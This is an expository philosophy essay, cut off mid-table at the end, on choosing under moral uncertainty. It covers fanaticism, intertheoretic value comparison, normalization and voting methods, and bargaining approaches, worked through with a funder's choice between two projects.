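Averaging lets an improbable moral view determine a choice if the stakes on that view are high enough. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) gives a mild example, in which a person can avoid a trivial awkwardness by lying. She has one-third credence in Kantian ethics, on which honesty scores 10 and the lie −100, and two-thirds in utilitarianism, on which they score 1 and 2. Honesty averages 4 and the lie −32, so averaging favors honesty even though the more probable view favors lying. Most people would find that acceptable. The objection, known as fanaticism, is that the same thing can happen even when the credence in the less probable view is minute.

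The objection matters in practice in population ethics. Greaves and Ord examine three kinds of choice: adding one person to the world, helping people now at some risk of extinction, and sacrificing some present well-being to settle other planets. In each, if the populations at stake are large enough, the average across views favors whatever the total view favors, however low a person's credence in the total view and even if many of the other views disagree.

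Simple arithmetic shows how this happens. Suppose a safety measure costs everyone alive a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours, and lowers the risk of immediate extinction by one in a million. Let the rival be presentism, which counts only people who exist now. The two views can share a unit if a year of a living person's life has the same value on both. If humanity would otherwise last T years at today's population, the measure gains T/1,000,000 years of future life for each person alive now, but only on the total view. Leaving aside the tiny gain in safety for living people, MEC favors the measure when the credence p in the total view satisfies

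p × T/1,000,000 > 1/1,000, or p > 1,000/T

| Length of the future at today's population | Credence in the total view above which it decides |
|---|---|
| 2,000 years | 50% |
| 100,000 years | 1% |
| 1 million years | 0.1% |
| 1 billion years | 0.0001% |

Greaves and Ord think it very plausible that real populations are large enough for this to happen, though the answer depends on how one compares the theories. They add that the dominant view may be a close relative of the total view that counts a life as an improvement only if its well-being exceeds some positive level. They also sympathize somewhat with readers who think the result refutes averaging. The effect is strongest against presentism and the average view, on which the stakes do not grow in proportion to the number of future people. A longer future alone does not settle the total view's disagreement with suffering-focused views,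 because the stakes on those views grow with it too.

A theory can also take over without any help from the facts. Davis (2025), in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, draws on a point of Baker's about amplified theories, which rank every option as the original does but multiply the stakes. Suppose a person gives 10% credence to contractualism, roughly the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. She gives 0.1% to a copy with 100,000 times the stakes. Taking the original's stakes as 1, their weights in the average are

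original: 0.10 × 1 = 0.1

amplified copy: 0.001 × 100,000 = 100

In the running example at k = 1, suppose the funder moves 0.4 percentage points of her credence, about a hundredth of what she gives the rival view, to a copy of that view with 1,000 times the stakes. Project C falls from 4.4 to about −11.6, while R rises from 2.0 to about 10. She would switch to R even though her total credence in the rival's ranking has not changed.

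If she amplified her favored view in the same proportion, C would win again. But nothing guarantees equal treatment, and there can be further copies with still larger stakes. If each copy is a hundred times less likely than the last but has a thousand times the stakes, each contributes ten times as much, and the sum grows without limit. The sum is finite only if credence falls fast enough as the stakes rise. A skeptic could also deny that two theories with identical rankings are different theories, which raises the question of what a common scale would measure.

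Infinite stakes are an even bigger problem for MEC. MacAskill and Ord imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a mildly harmful lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism but has 1% credence in a view on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If the lie is infinitely bad on that view, then under MEC Doug must not lie, however small his credence in the view. But he should also give some credence to a view on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. The average for each option is then undefined, so MEC cannot be used to choose between them.

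This matters for strict suffering-focused views, on which no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. Whether such a view dominates depends on how its scale is matched to those of other views. If happiness has the same value on both scales, suffering is infinitely bad by comparison and the suffering-focused view dominates. If suffering has the same value on both, happiness has only infinitesimal value on the suffering-focused view, and the ordinary views keep their influence. MacAskill and Ord suggest dividing one's credence between these two ways of setting the scale. In Doug's case, MEC permits the lie even if the second way gets only a ninety-ninth of the credence he gives to absolutism. They also suggest treating absolutist views as rankings that don't measure how much better one option is than another, which would take those views out of the average.

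### Whether fanaticism supports a veto

MacAskill and Ord mainly reply that fanaticism also arises with factual uncertainty. A tiny probability of an enormous benefit can dominate an ordinary expected-value calculation, so whatever solves the problem there should also solve it for moral views. Baker doubts that the solutions will carry over. A person can avoid the factual version if there is a limit to how much she values any outcome. But she can't impose a limit on the total view, on which each additional happy life adds as much value as the last. If she adopts a version with a limit, she has added another theory to her list, and the unlimited version still dominates unless her credence in it is zero.

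Rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks too. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that anyone who rejects it must accept, among other problems, rankings that depend on remote events the choice cannot affect, even events in ancient Egypt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents another argument, which compares benefiting one randomly chosen person out of n for certain with a 1-in-n chance of giving all n people a slightly larger benefit. Each person is equally likely to benefit either way but would gain more from the second option, so the second seems better. When n is large, choosing it means giving up a certain good for a tiny chance of a vast one. But fanatical rules also lead to paradoxes, such as requiring a person to prefer some gambles to every one of their possible outcomes.

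These difficulties count against using MEC without limiting the influence of extreme views, but they support the screen less than they may appear to. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, define a rule as fanatical if theories with little total credence can always determine its ranking when their ratings have the right form. They prove that both MEC and maximin are fanatical, however small that credence is. Maximin chooses the option whose worst rating is highest, and it is fanatical because it ignores credences.

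The screen ignores credences too once the list is fixed. The theorem does not strictly apply to the screen, which only removes options and does not rank them all, but a low-credence view can control the result even more easily. For a view with 0.1% credence to defeat project C under MEC, its stakes would have to be enormous, whereas under the screen it only has to be on the list and rate C at −0.1.

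Szabo and colleagues propose two remedies, and neither resembles a veto. The first is to drop the highest and lowest ratings, up to a fixed share of credence at each end, and average the rest. If the share is 10%, both of the funder's views still count in the running example, and she chooses as she would under MEC. The second is to pick the option with the highest median rating, weighted by credence. This rule is not fanatical at all, and it selects C, whose median is 10, over R, whose median is 2. But when one view has more than half the credence, the median is always that view's rating, so the rival has no effect on the choice. Davis thinks the evidence for any such rule is weak and takes the uncertainty as a reason to diversify, while other philosophers would have the views bargain. Neither approach implies that each view should be able to stop a project.

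The screen's defenders can keep out fringe views by setting a minimum credence, such as 5%. MEC can use the same cutoff, which would also exclude Davis's amplified copy. But with a cutoff, the result under either method depends on how finely the funder divides her theories. If she split a rival view with 40% credence into ten variants with 4% each, all ten would be excluded. Without a cutoff, the split would change nothing under MEC, because ten variants with the same ratings together carry as much weight as the single view did.

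## Can value be compared across moral theories?

In the running example, MEC selects project C if the exchange rate k is below 2 and project R if it is above 2. Skeptics think no value of k is correct, because moral theories have no common unit. Other philosophers have proposed ways to find one. Their proposals give rates from 0.5 to 5 for C and R, so the funder's grant can depend on which proposal she accepts.

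### The case against comparison

The numbers that represent a moral view come from its ranking of gambles. On the favored view, C is worth five times as much as R because a 20% chance of C, with nothing otherwise, is exactly as good as R for certain. On the rival view, C is twice as bad as R is good because doing nothing is exactly as good as a gamble with a one-third chance of C and a two-thirds chance of R. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theorem guarantees that numbers can represent any such ranking that meets certain structural conditions. But each view's unit is arbitrary, so neither ranking contains any information about k. MacAskill and colleagues call this the arbitrary unit argument and credit it to Ittay Nissan-Rozen.

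Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, separates this Scale Problem from a Reference Problem, which is that theories can disagree about what moral value is, as well as about how much of it an option has. He cites Edward Gracely, among others, for the Reference Problem and lists him among the defenders of My Favorite Theory. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the example of one theory on which only happiness matters and another on which only cultivating virtue matters. Neither theory includes a rate for trading happiness against virtue, so averaging their verdicts looks like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

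Brian Hedden argues that even natural-looking comparisons lead to absurd results. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If average happiness starts at 1, the total rises by 6 billion and the average falls by 0.5. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, the stakes are 12 billion times as large on the total view as on the average view. MEC then favors the policy unless the decision-maker is more than 99.99999999% confident in the average view. Changing the exchange rate doesn't solve the problem, because for any given fall in the average, the average view will dominate when the population increase is small and the total view when it is large.

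MacAskill and colleagues reply that a few hard cases show at most that some theories cannot be compared. Other comparisons seem easy. If two versions of utilitarianism differ only on whether animals count, it is natural to think that saving a human life matters equally on both. People also compare moral views when they say that they once considered stealing from big corporations mildly wrong and now consider it outrageous. If the arbitrary unit argument succeeded, all such comparisons would be meaningless.

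They also deny that high stakes are a reason to reject a comparison. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Nobody would have concluded that destroying the planet must be less bad than it seemed because the stakes were enormous.

In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney makes the more modest claim that if some moral theories are comparable, a person can weigh her uncertainty between those theories, even if she can't do so for every pair. A funder therefore only needs to know whether her favored view and its rival are comparable.

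### Finding something both views value

Andrew Sepielli once proposed comparing value across two theories by finding options whose relative values are the same on both. For example, if the gap in value between options X and Y is twice the gap between Y and Z on both theories, he suggested treating each gap as equally large on both.

This method can give inconsistent answers. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, agree that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one. Suppose utilitarian value is years of life and prioritarian value is the square root of those years. If each person is 16 and would live nine more years, saving one is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on the first theory and √25 − √16 = 1 on the second, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If each person is 64, the prioritarian value is √73 − √64,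 or about 0.54, and one unit equals about 17. Sepielli later abandoned the proposal because of this problem. The method wouldn't help with C and R anyway, since the two views disagree even about which project is better.

Tarsney looks for agreement about what has value instead. His example is Clara, who is certain that pleasure matters and unsure whether beauty also matters in itself. Let p be her credence that only pleasure matters. A hedon is a unit of pleasure, and an aestheton is the amount of beauty worth one hedon on the theory that values both. The expected value of an option O is then

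EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) × aesthetons(O)

If p is 0.7, ten aesthetons count for as much as three hedons. The calculation works because Clara has no doubts about how much pleasure matters, or why. A theory that values two things can also connect theories that value only one of them. For example, someone who has some credence in a theory that values both pleasure and knowledge can use its exchange rate to compare a pleasure-only theory with a knowledge-only one.

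The running example could have this kind of common ground. Suppose R relieves pain in people alive today, and that relief is valuable for the same reasons on both the total view and a person-affecting rival. Then R's 2 units on one view equal its 2 units on the other, so k is 1 and MEC favors C.

Something can matter in two moral theories without mattering equally in both. Someone might accept hedonism only if moral facts are independent of human attitudes, and a theory with several values only if morality consists in what people happen to care about. Pleasure has value in both theories, but Tarsney sees no obvious reason to think it is equally valuable in each.

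MacAskill and colleagues describe another difficulty. Suppose someone considers three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge; on the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty; and on the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. No single set of values for these goods fits all three theories. Tarsney answers that a person should assume a good has the same value on every theory unless she has a belief that explains the difference. His critics say this assumes what the skeptic denies, that the person must have some belief about how the theories compare.

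The difficulty is more serious when a rival view shares two values with the favored view but weighs them differently. Suppose the favored view is the total view, and on the rival view a unit of suffering matters ten times as much as a unit of happiness. The table gives amounts of happiness and suffering, rounded to one decimal place, that produce the values in the running example.

| | Happiness added | Suffering added | Total view | Rival, matched on happiness | Rival, matched on suffering |
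|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project C | 13.3 | 3.3 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Project R | 1.1 | −0.9 | 2 | 10 | 1 |

If a unit of happiness has the same value on both views, suffering is ten times as bad on the rival view, and C's value on that view is 13.3 − 10 × 3.3, or about −20. If a unit of suffering has the same value on both, happiness is worth only a tenth as much on the rival view, and C's value is about −2. The rival view ranks the options the same way under either assumption, but the differences in value between them are ten times as large under the first.

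The rival's original numbers were −4 for C and 2 for R, so k is 5 when the two views are matched on happiness and 0.5 when they are matched on suffering. When k is 5, R scores higher, at 5.2 to C's −2. When k is 0.5, C scores higher, at 5.2 to R's 1.6. The two views agree on a lot here, but the funder still can't choose a project. She needs to know whether the rival view treats suffering as worse than the total view does or happiness as less valuable, and she can't learn this from the 10-to-1 weighting.

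### One scale for every theory

MacAskill and colleagues think theories are comparable because choiceworthiness is a real quantity, like mass. Philosophers disagree about whether facts about mass are fundamentally relations between objects, such as one being heavier than another, or whether each object has its own mass, which explains those relations. If everything had twice its actual mass, all the relations would be the same, so only someone who holds the second view can easily say how that universe would differ from ours.

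By analogy, each option would have one amount of choiceworthiness if the favored view were true and another if the rival were true. Both amounts are on the same scale, so they have a ratio even if nobody knows it. An amplified copy of a theory is then a different theory. *Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of someone who values her family's welfare more than that of strangers and then comes to think everyone's welfare counts equally. She may have decided that family relationships add no moral value, or that she should regard everyone as family. Both conclusions lead to the same ranking of options, but strangers matter more under the second.

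The same reasoning suggests how to choose between the two matches in the table. If a funder is drawn to the suffering-focused view because she now thinks agony is much worse than she had supposed, it makes sense to keep the value of happiness fixed, so k is 5. If she is drawn to it because she now thinks happiness is less valuable than she had supposed, she should keep the value of suffering fixed, so k is 0.5.

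If she isn't sure, she can divide her credence between the two versions, as MacAskill and Ord suggested for strict views. With half on each, the average rate is 2.75 and she chooses R. She would choose C only if she gave the happiness match less than a third of her credence. MacAskill and colleagues say people should judge how plausible each version is by the usual methods of ethics, using intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. Those methods can rule out a prioritarianism that values an extra year for a typical person in a rich country a million times as highly as utilitarianism does. They are less likely to settle whether k is above or below 2.

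The average also depends on which view's stakes the funder holds fixed. The figure of 2.75 comes from holding the favored view's stakes fixed and treating the rival's as uncertain. If she instead holds the rival's stakes fixed, each of the favored view's units is worth either 1/5 or 2 of the rival's units, for an average of 1.1. This is equivalent to a k of about 0.91, so she would fund C instead, even though the two possible rates and her credence in each are unchanged. A universal scale implies that there is a right answer about the stakes on each view, but gives her no way to measure them.

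The account also has a metaphysical drawback, because it requires moral properties that exist independently of anyone's attitudes. Its authors concede that a person with some credence in the relational view of choiceworthiness may be unable to compare some theories.

*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes another approach, proposed by Jennifer Carr in 2020, in which a person assigns probabilities to how choiceworthy an option might be instead of to whole theories. The funder might think there is a 60% chance that C is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −4, which gives an expected value of 4.4. She doesn't need a separate exchange rate, but she has to judge both possibilities on one scale to arrive at the −4. If she doubts that she can put two theories on one scale, she will probably doubt that she can do this too.

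### Working backwards from choices

Jacob Ross suggested starting from judgments about what a person should do. If the funder is sure that she should choose R when her credences are 0.6 and 0.4, then k must be at least 2. On one version of this idea, such facts about appropriate choice make a comparison true. MacAskill and colleagues name John Broome and Stefan Riedener as supporters of that version. Riedener has since defended constructivism about intertheoretic comparisons.

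The objection is that our judgments about what we should do depend on comparisons between theories, so they can't be what makes those comparisons true. In the example of Singer's argument for giving to the poor, a person judges that she should donate because a great deal is at stake if he is right. Tarsney adds that the method doesn't explain why a certain number of units on one theory equals a given wrong on another, and that these judgments may not be reliable.

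A funder could still use her judgments as evidence about the exchange rate k. Suppose she is confident that a project worth 10 on the favored view and −1 on the rival is better than doing nothing, and that one worth 10 and −20 is worse. At her credences, the first judgment implies that k is below 15 and the second that it is above 0.75. This rules out extreme rates, but both C and R are still possible choices. To narrow the range further, she would have to judge cases close to her actual decision, and those are the ones she was unsure about.

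Sepielli suggested using blame as the common measure, so that two wrongs are equally serious if a person would be equally disposed to blame someone for them. But depressed or easygoing people may not blame anyone much, whatever the theory. Asking how much blame is fitting would be more plausible, but then we would need to explain what it means for one act to deserve exactly twice as much blame as another, which again requires a scale.

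### Giving each view an equal say

The remaining way to get a number is to rescale the views by a statistical rule. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. In the running example, the favored view's ratings range from 0 to 10 and the rival's from −4 to 2. Making the ranges equal gives k = 10/6, or about 1.67, and C scores higher than R, 3.3 to 2.5.

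Lockhart defended the equal-range rule by analogy with voting, in which each person's vote counts equally however strongly they feel. MacAskill and colleagues argue that equal ranges fail to give theories an equal say. They imagine someone who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value. The lower limit is as bad as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. She has 1% credence in an absolutist view that divides acts into permissible and wrong. If lying is wrong on that view, equal ranges make a lie as bad as the agony of 10 billion people. She must then tell the truth to a murderer who has come for her family, even if her credence in absolutism is only one in 100 million.

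They prefer to equalize the variance, the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. In the example, the favored view's ratings have a standard deviation of 4.32 and the rival's 2.49, so k is about 1.73. C still wins, by 3.2 to 2.6.

One argument for equalizing variance begins with the fact that a theory that rates every option the same can never affect a choice. We can represent a theory's ratings of n options as a point in n-dimensional space. The farther this point is from the line on which all ratings are equal, the more influence the theory has for a given credence. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equalizing variance puts every theory at the same distance. A second argument, from voting power, also leads to equalizing variance. It requires that a tiny increase in a person's credence in any theory improve her decisions by the same amount, as that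 theory measures improvement. Both results come from the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt.

Both methods are flawed because an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the funder could also pay for a project worth −5 on the favored view and 0 on the rival. Nobody would choose it, since it is worse than doing nothing on the favored view and no better on the rival. But including it widens the favored view's range from 10 to 15, which raises k to 2.5, so R now beats C by 3.2 to 2.0.

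| Options considered | k with equal ranges | k with equal variances |
|---|---|---|
| C, R and nothing | 1.67 (C wins) | 1.73 (C wins) |
| The same, plus a project worth (−5, 0) | 2.5 (R wins) | 2.48 (R wins) |
| C, R and four ways of keeping the money | 1.67 (C wins) | 2.03 (R wins) |

The last row shows a problem that affects only variance. If the funder could leave the money in any of four bank accounts and counts each account as a separate option, she should switch from C to R. MacAskill and colleagues answer that each option needs a weight, so that splitting one option into four also splits its weight. That solves the problem of duplicates, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give C, R and doing nothing. Even with weights, the useless project still has an effect unless its weight is very small.

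The funder could avoid that effect by calculating the rate once, over all possible options, and using it for every decision. She would then need to know how good each option is on each view, and how much weight it has. She could not equalize the ranges if one of her views were the total view, which sets no limit on how good or bad an option can be. The variance can still be finite if extreme options have little enough weight, but nobody has a way to estimate it.

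Mainly for these practical reasons, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to use only the options at hand. They accept that this makes choices depend on which other options are available, and say it would be reasonable to find that unacceptable and use all possible options instead. A rate that depends on the available options also changes from one grant to the next, which can leave a funder with less value on every view, as the example of two successive grants showed.

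They don't claim that the statistical methods show how theories really compare. Suppose someone is unsure whether animals count, and a world contains 100 people and 800 animals. If animals count, each animal's life is worth half as much as a person's, so the world is worth 500. If they don't, it is worth 100. Equalizing the two views' ranges would shrink the 500 to 100, so the people would be worth only 20 on the view that includes animals. But someone can start to care about animals without caring less about people. Equalizing variance is meant for cases where no real comparison exists, and in those cases k = 1.73 is a policy for reaching a decision.

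### Views without precise numbers

Some moral views may only rank options. For these, MacAskill and colleagues favor the Borda rule, counting wins minus losses on each view and weighting the scores by credence. The favored view ranks C first, then R, then doing nothing. The rival ranks R first, then doing nothing, then C. The scores are

C: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) = 0.4

R: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8

R therefore wins, however much more valuable C is on the favored view. But the choice again depends on an option nobody would select. If doing nothing were not an option, C would win, because the view with more credence ranks it above R.

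If the rival view only ranks the options, while the favored view also measures how much better one is than another, the funder can keep the favored view's numbers and use Borda scores for the rival, after rescaling both sets to the same variance. C then wins by 3.9 to 3.3. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively recommend this method, but say the rescaled scores do not represent real amounts of choiceworthiness on the rival view.

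*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* questions whether any credible moral theory is only a ranking. Suppose the options are giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving $4,999, and bombing a school. If a theory only ranked them, the second could not be slightly worse than the first and the third vastly worse. It is more plausible that some theories have imprecise values, much as Chile spans a range of latitudes. On such a theory, one option can be far better than another even without an exact ratio between their values.

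A decision rule for imprecise values has to work with a range of rates. Suppose every k from 0.5 to 5 is equally faithful to the two views. C is best at one end of the range and R at the other, so a permissive rule allows both. It rules out doing nothing, because R is better at every rate. If the theories provide only rankings, rules of this sort may forbid only dominated options. The paper's author treats that as a test. If the result seems too permissive, we may have the wrong decision rule, or the theories may contain more information about the size of differences in value than we thought.

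Other views don't fit a scale because they contain absolute prohibitions. Tarsney imagines David, who believes that an absolute duty binds him whenever he is more than 50% sure that its conditions hold. If he thinks he probably promised to do something, for example, he must do it. Theories that share such a procedure for factual doubts could use it for moral doubts too, without averaging. If David were 80% sure that he had promised and 70% sure that promises bind absolutely, the combined probability would be 56%, and he would keep the promise. But the procedure can't weigh a prohibition against the total view's large numbers.

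Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that how a person combines moral theories should be determined by the theories' content, including their accounts of what value is and what justifies their verdicts. So a funder who is uncertain between the total view and a suffering-focused view may need a different method from one who is uncertain between the total view and an absolute rule.

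### Comparing desires

Makins thinks the search for a common moral unit is a mistake. Decision theory normally tells people how to pursue what they want, given what they believe, whereas MEC uses values taken from moral theories. He proposes that the funder ask how much she would want each option if each moral theory were true. She would then weight the answers by her credence in each theory and choose the option with the highest total.

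Both sets of answers describe the strength of one person's desires, so they share a scale. If the strengths of the funder's desires match the numbers in the running example, she would choose C, as she would under MEC when k is 1. A funder who cared three times as much about the outcome if the rival were true would have −12 and 6 in place of −4 and 2, and she would choose R. The method also works for rankings and absolute rules, since anyone can imagine that lying is forbidden and consider how much she would want to avoid it. A theory's enormous stakes can dominate the decision only if she would care about them just as much.

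Richard Bradley, a philosopher of decision theory, objects that a supposition is a standpoint from which a person evaluates things, and that we can compare two options only from the same standpoint. Makins replies that people compare options across standpoints all the time, as when someone wants to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it is raining. Comparing strengths of belief across suppositions causes no trouble either.

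A harder problem is that the answers depend on what the funder cares about. Two funders could agree about the projects, the moral views and the probability of each view, yet choose different projects because one would care less about suffering even if the suffering-focused view were true. Makins accepts this. His account concerns only whether people choose effective means to their own ends, and he allows that those ends can be criticized on moral grounds. But a funder who wants her desires to match what matters on each theory still has to decide how strongly to oppose C if the rival is true, which is the question about k again.

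## Does incomparability justify the restriction?

A funder who rejects every method for fixing an exchange rate cannot use MEC to choose between projects C and R. She can still apply the robustness screen, but several other rules also work without an exchange rate, and under some of them she would choose C.

### From no exchange rate to no grant

The argument for the screen starts from the skeptic's claim that no exchange rate exists between the favored view and its rival. If so, the funder can rely only on comparisons on which all the views agree, so she should fund a project only if every view rates it at least as highly as doing nothing.

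It is hard to dispute that if every moral theory rates one action above another, the combined ranking must do so too. *Accounting for Context* (2026), which studies how credences in moral theories might change with context, defines this as a weak Pareto principle. The principle applies only where the theories agree.

In the running example, the views agree that R is better than doing nothing, because R is worth 2 on each view and doing nothing is worth 0. They disagree about whether C is better than R, and about whether C is better than doing nothing. A funder who relies only on agreement can therefore rule out doing nothing, but she has no grounds to rule out C.

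The argument's last step therefore doesn't follow. If C can't be ranked against doing nothing, neither option is better. The same premises would also support the reverse screen, under which the funder rejects a project only if every view rates it below doing nothing. That screen also relies only on agreement among the views, and it admits C.

C and doing nothing aren't equally good, either. Suppose someone improves C so that it is worth 11 on the favored view and −3 on the rival. The improved version is better than C on both views, so if C were exactly as good as doing nothing, the improved version would be better than doing nothing. But the views still disagree about that. The funder therefore can't treat the choice as a tie and let a small consideration, such as saved paperwork, decide against C.

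For a single grant, then, incomparability permits the screen's choice but does not require it. Neither R nor C is a mistake according to the shared ranking. Over a series of grants, always choosing the robust option can produce less value on every view, as the example of two successive years showed. Incomparability also leaves the loss on the favored view in place, since it makes only the loss in expected choiceworthiness undefined.

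### Why inaction might deserve priority

To justify the restriction, its defenders must also assume that a person should not act when the moral views she takes seriously disagree about whether acting is better than not acting and nothing settles the disagreement.

The best defense of this premise starts from the difference between doing harm and failing to help. If the funder pays for C and the rival view is correct, her grant does harm, whereas refusing C when the favored view is correct only withholds a benefit. Many people think causing harm needs a stronger justification than withholding help, especially from people who have no claim on the money. When a grant might harm people, a funder can normally justify it to them by saying that its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. She can't honestly say that about C if no exchange rate exists.

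Work on the ethics of risk gives this some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage, so a large benefit to other people isn't enough.

But Hansson's criterion applies to a system of risks, so it fits the package screen better than the single-item screen. A pedestrian may accept some danger from traffic because she also benefits from living in a society where people can drive. Similarly, C might be acceptable within a program that does some good overall on the rival view. According to the encyclopedia, banning every risk of grave harm to innocent people would also be unworkable. Any criminal justice system will sometimes convict an innocent person, and even slightly polluting technologies harm people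 who never agreed to them.

The moral importance of the distinction between doing and allowing is also disputed. People who hold the total view in its usual consequentialist form deny that the distinction matters in itself, as do many people with suffering-focused views. A funder who applies it to every grant treats its importance as certain while remaining unsure about the rest of ethics. If she is also unsure whether the distinction matters, that claim belongs among the views she is weighing, and she needs some other reason to let it govern all of them.

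The defense is weak for some AI interventions the screen excludes. A strict suffering-focused view counts against preventing an extinction-level pandemic because later generations may create minds that suffer. Other people, not the funder, would inflict that suffering, perhaps centuries later, and anyone who takes the distinction between doing and allowing harm seriously will usually assign much of the responsibility to those people. The defense is stronger for a campaign to slow AI, because the person-affecting objection is that the campaign would keep lifesaving medicine from people alive today.

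The screen also has trouble with existing grants. Suppose the funder has paid for C for years and could now cancel it. If doing nothing means letting the payments continue, then canceling counts as an intervention. Canceling is worth −10 on the favored view and 4 on the rival, so it fails the screen, and she must keep funding a project that the screen would not have let her start. She can avoid this by defining doing nothing as giving the project no money. But then "doing nothing" may require her to cancel a program that people depend on, and the appeal to doing and allowing no longer clearly supports the screen.

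### Favorite views and votes

Philosophers who doubt that theories are comparable have mostly proposed other rules. My Favorite Theory, as noted earlier, selects C. Under My Favorite Option, the funder picks the option most likely to be right, which is again C, because C is best on a view with credence 0.6 and R on a view with credence 0.4.

My Favorite Option depends on how the funder divides up her options. Suppose her 0.6 is split equally between two versions of the favored view that differ only over whether C should spend slightly more on staff. If C with the extra spending and C without it count as two options, each has a 0.3 chance of being right, and R wins with 0.4. If they count as one, C wins with 0.6.

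*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) proposes that when nobody knows how moral theories compare, a theory's influence should depend only on a person's credence in it and not on the scale of its numbers. This principle, which the paper calls Proportional Say, gives a general reason to consider voting. The screen ignores credences once the list of views is fixed, so a skeptic who accepts Proportional Say has a reason to reject the screen.

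The Borda count does choose R. The table uses its simplest form, which gives an option one point for each alternative it beats.

| Option | Points on favored view | Points on rival view | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |

R wins, scoring 1.4 to C's 1.2. The version used earlier, which also subtracts losses, gives different scores but the same order. C would win if the funder's credence in the favored view were above two-thirds, so the rival view affects the result but cannot rule out C by itself.

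R's win depends on which other options are available. Suppose another applicant offers a slightly worse copy of C, worth 9 on the favored view and −4.5 on the rival. Nobody would choose the copy over C, since C is better on both views. But C now beats three options on the favored view and one on the rival, for a score of 2.2. R beats one on the favored view and three on the rival, for a score of 1.8, so the funder switches from R to C. This switch violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option should not change the choice between the others.

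Approval voting depends on a different arbitrary choice, the threshold for approval. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to the Moral Parliament Tool described earlier, explains that by default a worldview approves any division of the budget that gives it at least 80% of the value of its ideal division. If project C gets a share x of the funder's budget and R gets the rest, then with constant returns the mixture is worth 2 + 8x on the favored view and 2 − 6x on the rival. The favored view approves any share for C of 75% or more, while the rival approves only shares below about 7%. The favored view has more credence, so C gets at least three-quarters of the money. With a 30% threshold, both views would approve any share for C between 12.5% and about 23%.

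### Bargaining over a budget

Jane plans to give away her fortune, but she can't decide between a moral theory on which she should fund deworming pills for children far away and one on which she should support soup kitchens in her own town. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant think she should divide the money in proportion to her credence in each theory (*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, *Ergo*, 2025). They call this Proportionality and note that some large donors apparently already follow it, including the couple whose fortune Open Philanthropy was set up to give away.

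Proportionality can waste money, however. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine that Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. She could fund a fertility program, a contraception program or malaria nets. If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to each, the value of her giving is

total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

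An even split between fertility and contraception is worth 0 on both theories, while spending everything on nets is worth 3 on both. Jane should therefore imagine a representative for each theory, give each one a share of the money, and let them make deals. In this case, the representatives would agree to buy nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues call this approach the Moral Marketplace Theory.

The screen would also lead Jane to the nets, since the other two programs are contested. But bargaining reaches that result only because the contested programs cancel each other out. In St. Jules's example, where an even split between two contested options beats the robust one on both views, the representatives would keep the split.

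Kaczmarek and colleagues use a formula from the mathematician John Nash to work out which deal the representatives would reach. It selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains relative to what happens if they fail to agree. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) had already applied a version that raises each theory's gain to the power of the person's credence in that theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave out the exponents because in their model a theory with more credence already starts with more money.

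Suppose project C again gets a share x of the funder's budget and R gets the rest. If the fallback is doing nothing, the weighted formula maximizes

(2 + 8x)^0.6 × (2 − 6x)^0.4

Raising x increases the gain on the favored view and reduces the gain on the rival. At the best x, the two proportional changes balance once each is weighted by credence:

0.6 × 8 / (2 + 8x) = 0.4 × 6 / (2 − 6x)

4.8 × (2 − 6x) = 2.4 × (2 + 8x)

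4.8 = 48x

So x = 0.1, and C gets 10% of the budget. This mixture is worth 2.8 on the favored view and 1.4 on the rival.

Now suppose that, without a deal, each view's representative spends that view's share of the budget. The favored view's representative puts 60% of the budget into C, and the rival's puts 40% into R. This is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 on the favored view and 0.6 × (−4) + 0.4 × 2 = −1.6 on the rival. Moving money from C to R makes the result worse on the favored view, and moving it from R to C makes it worse on the rival. Leaving part of R's share unspent makes it worse on both, and no other change improves it on both. The representatives therefore have no deal that would benefit both views, so C keeps 60%.

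Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss other possible fallbacks. One is a "random dictator", a lottery that gives each theory's top choice a chance equal to the person's credence in that theory. Another combines the worst available result for each theory, even if no single option would produce all of them.

| Fallback | Favored view | Rival view | Share for C |
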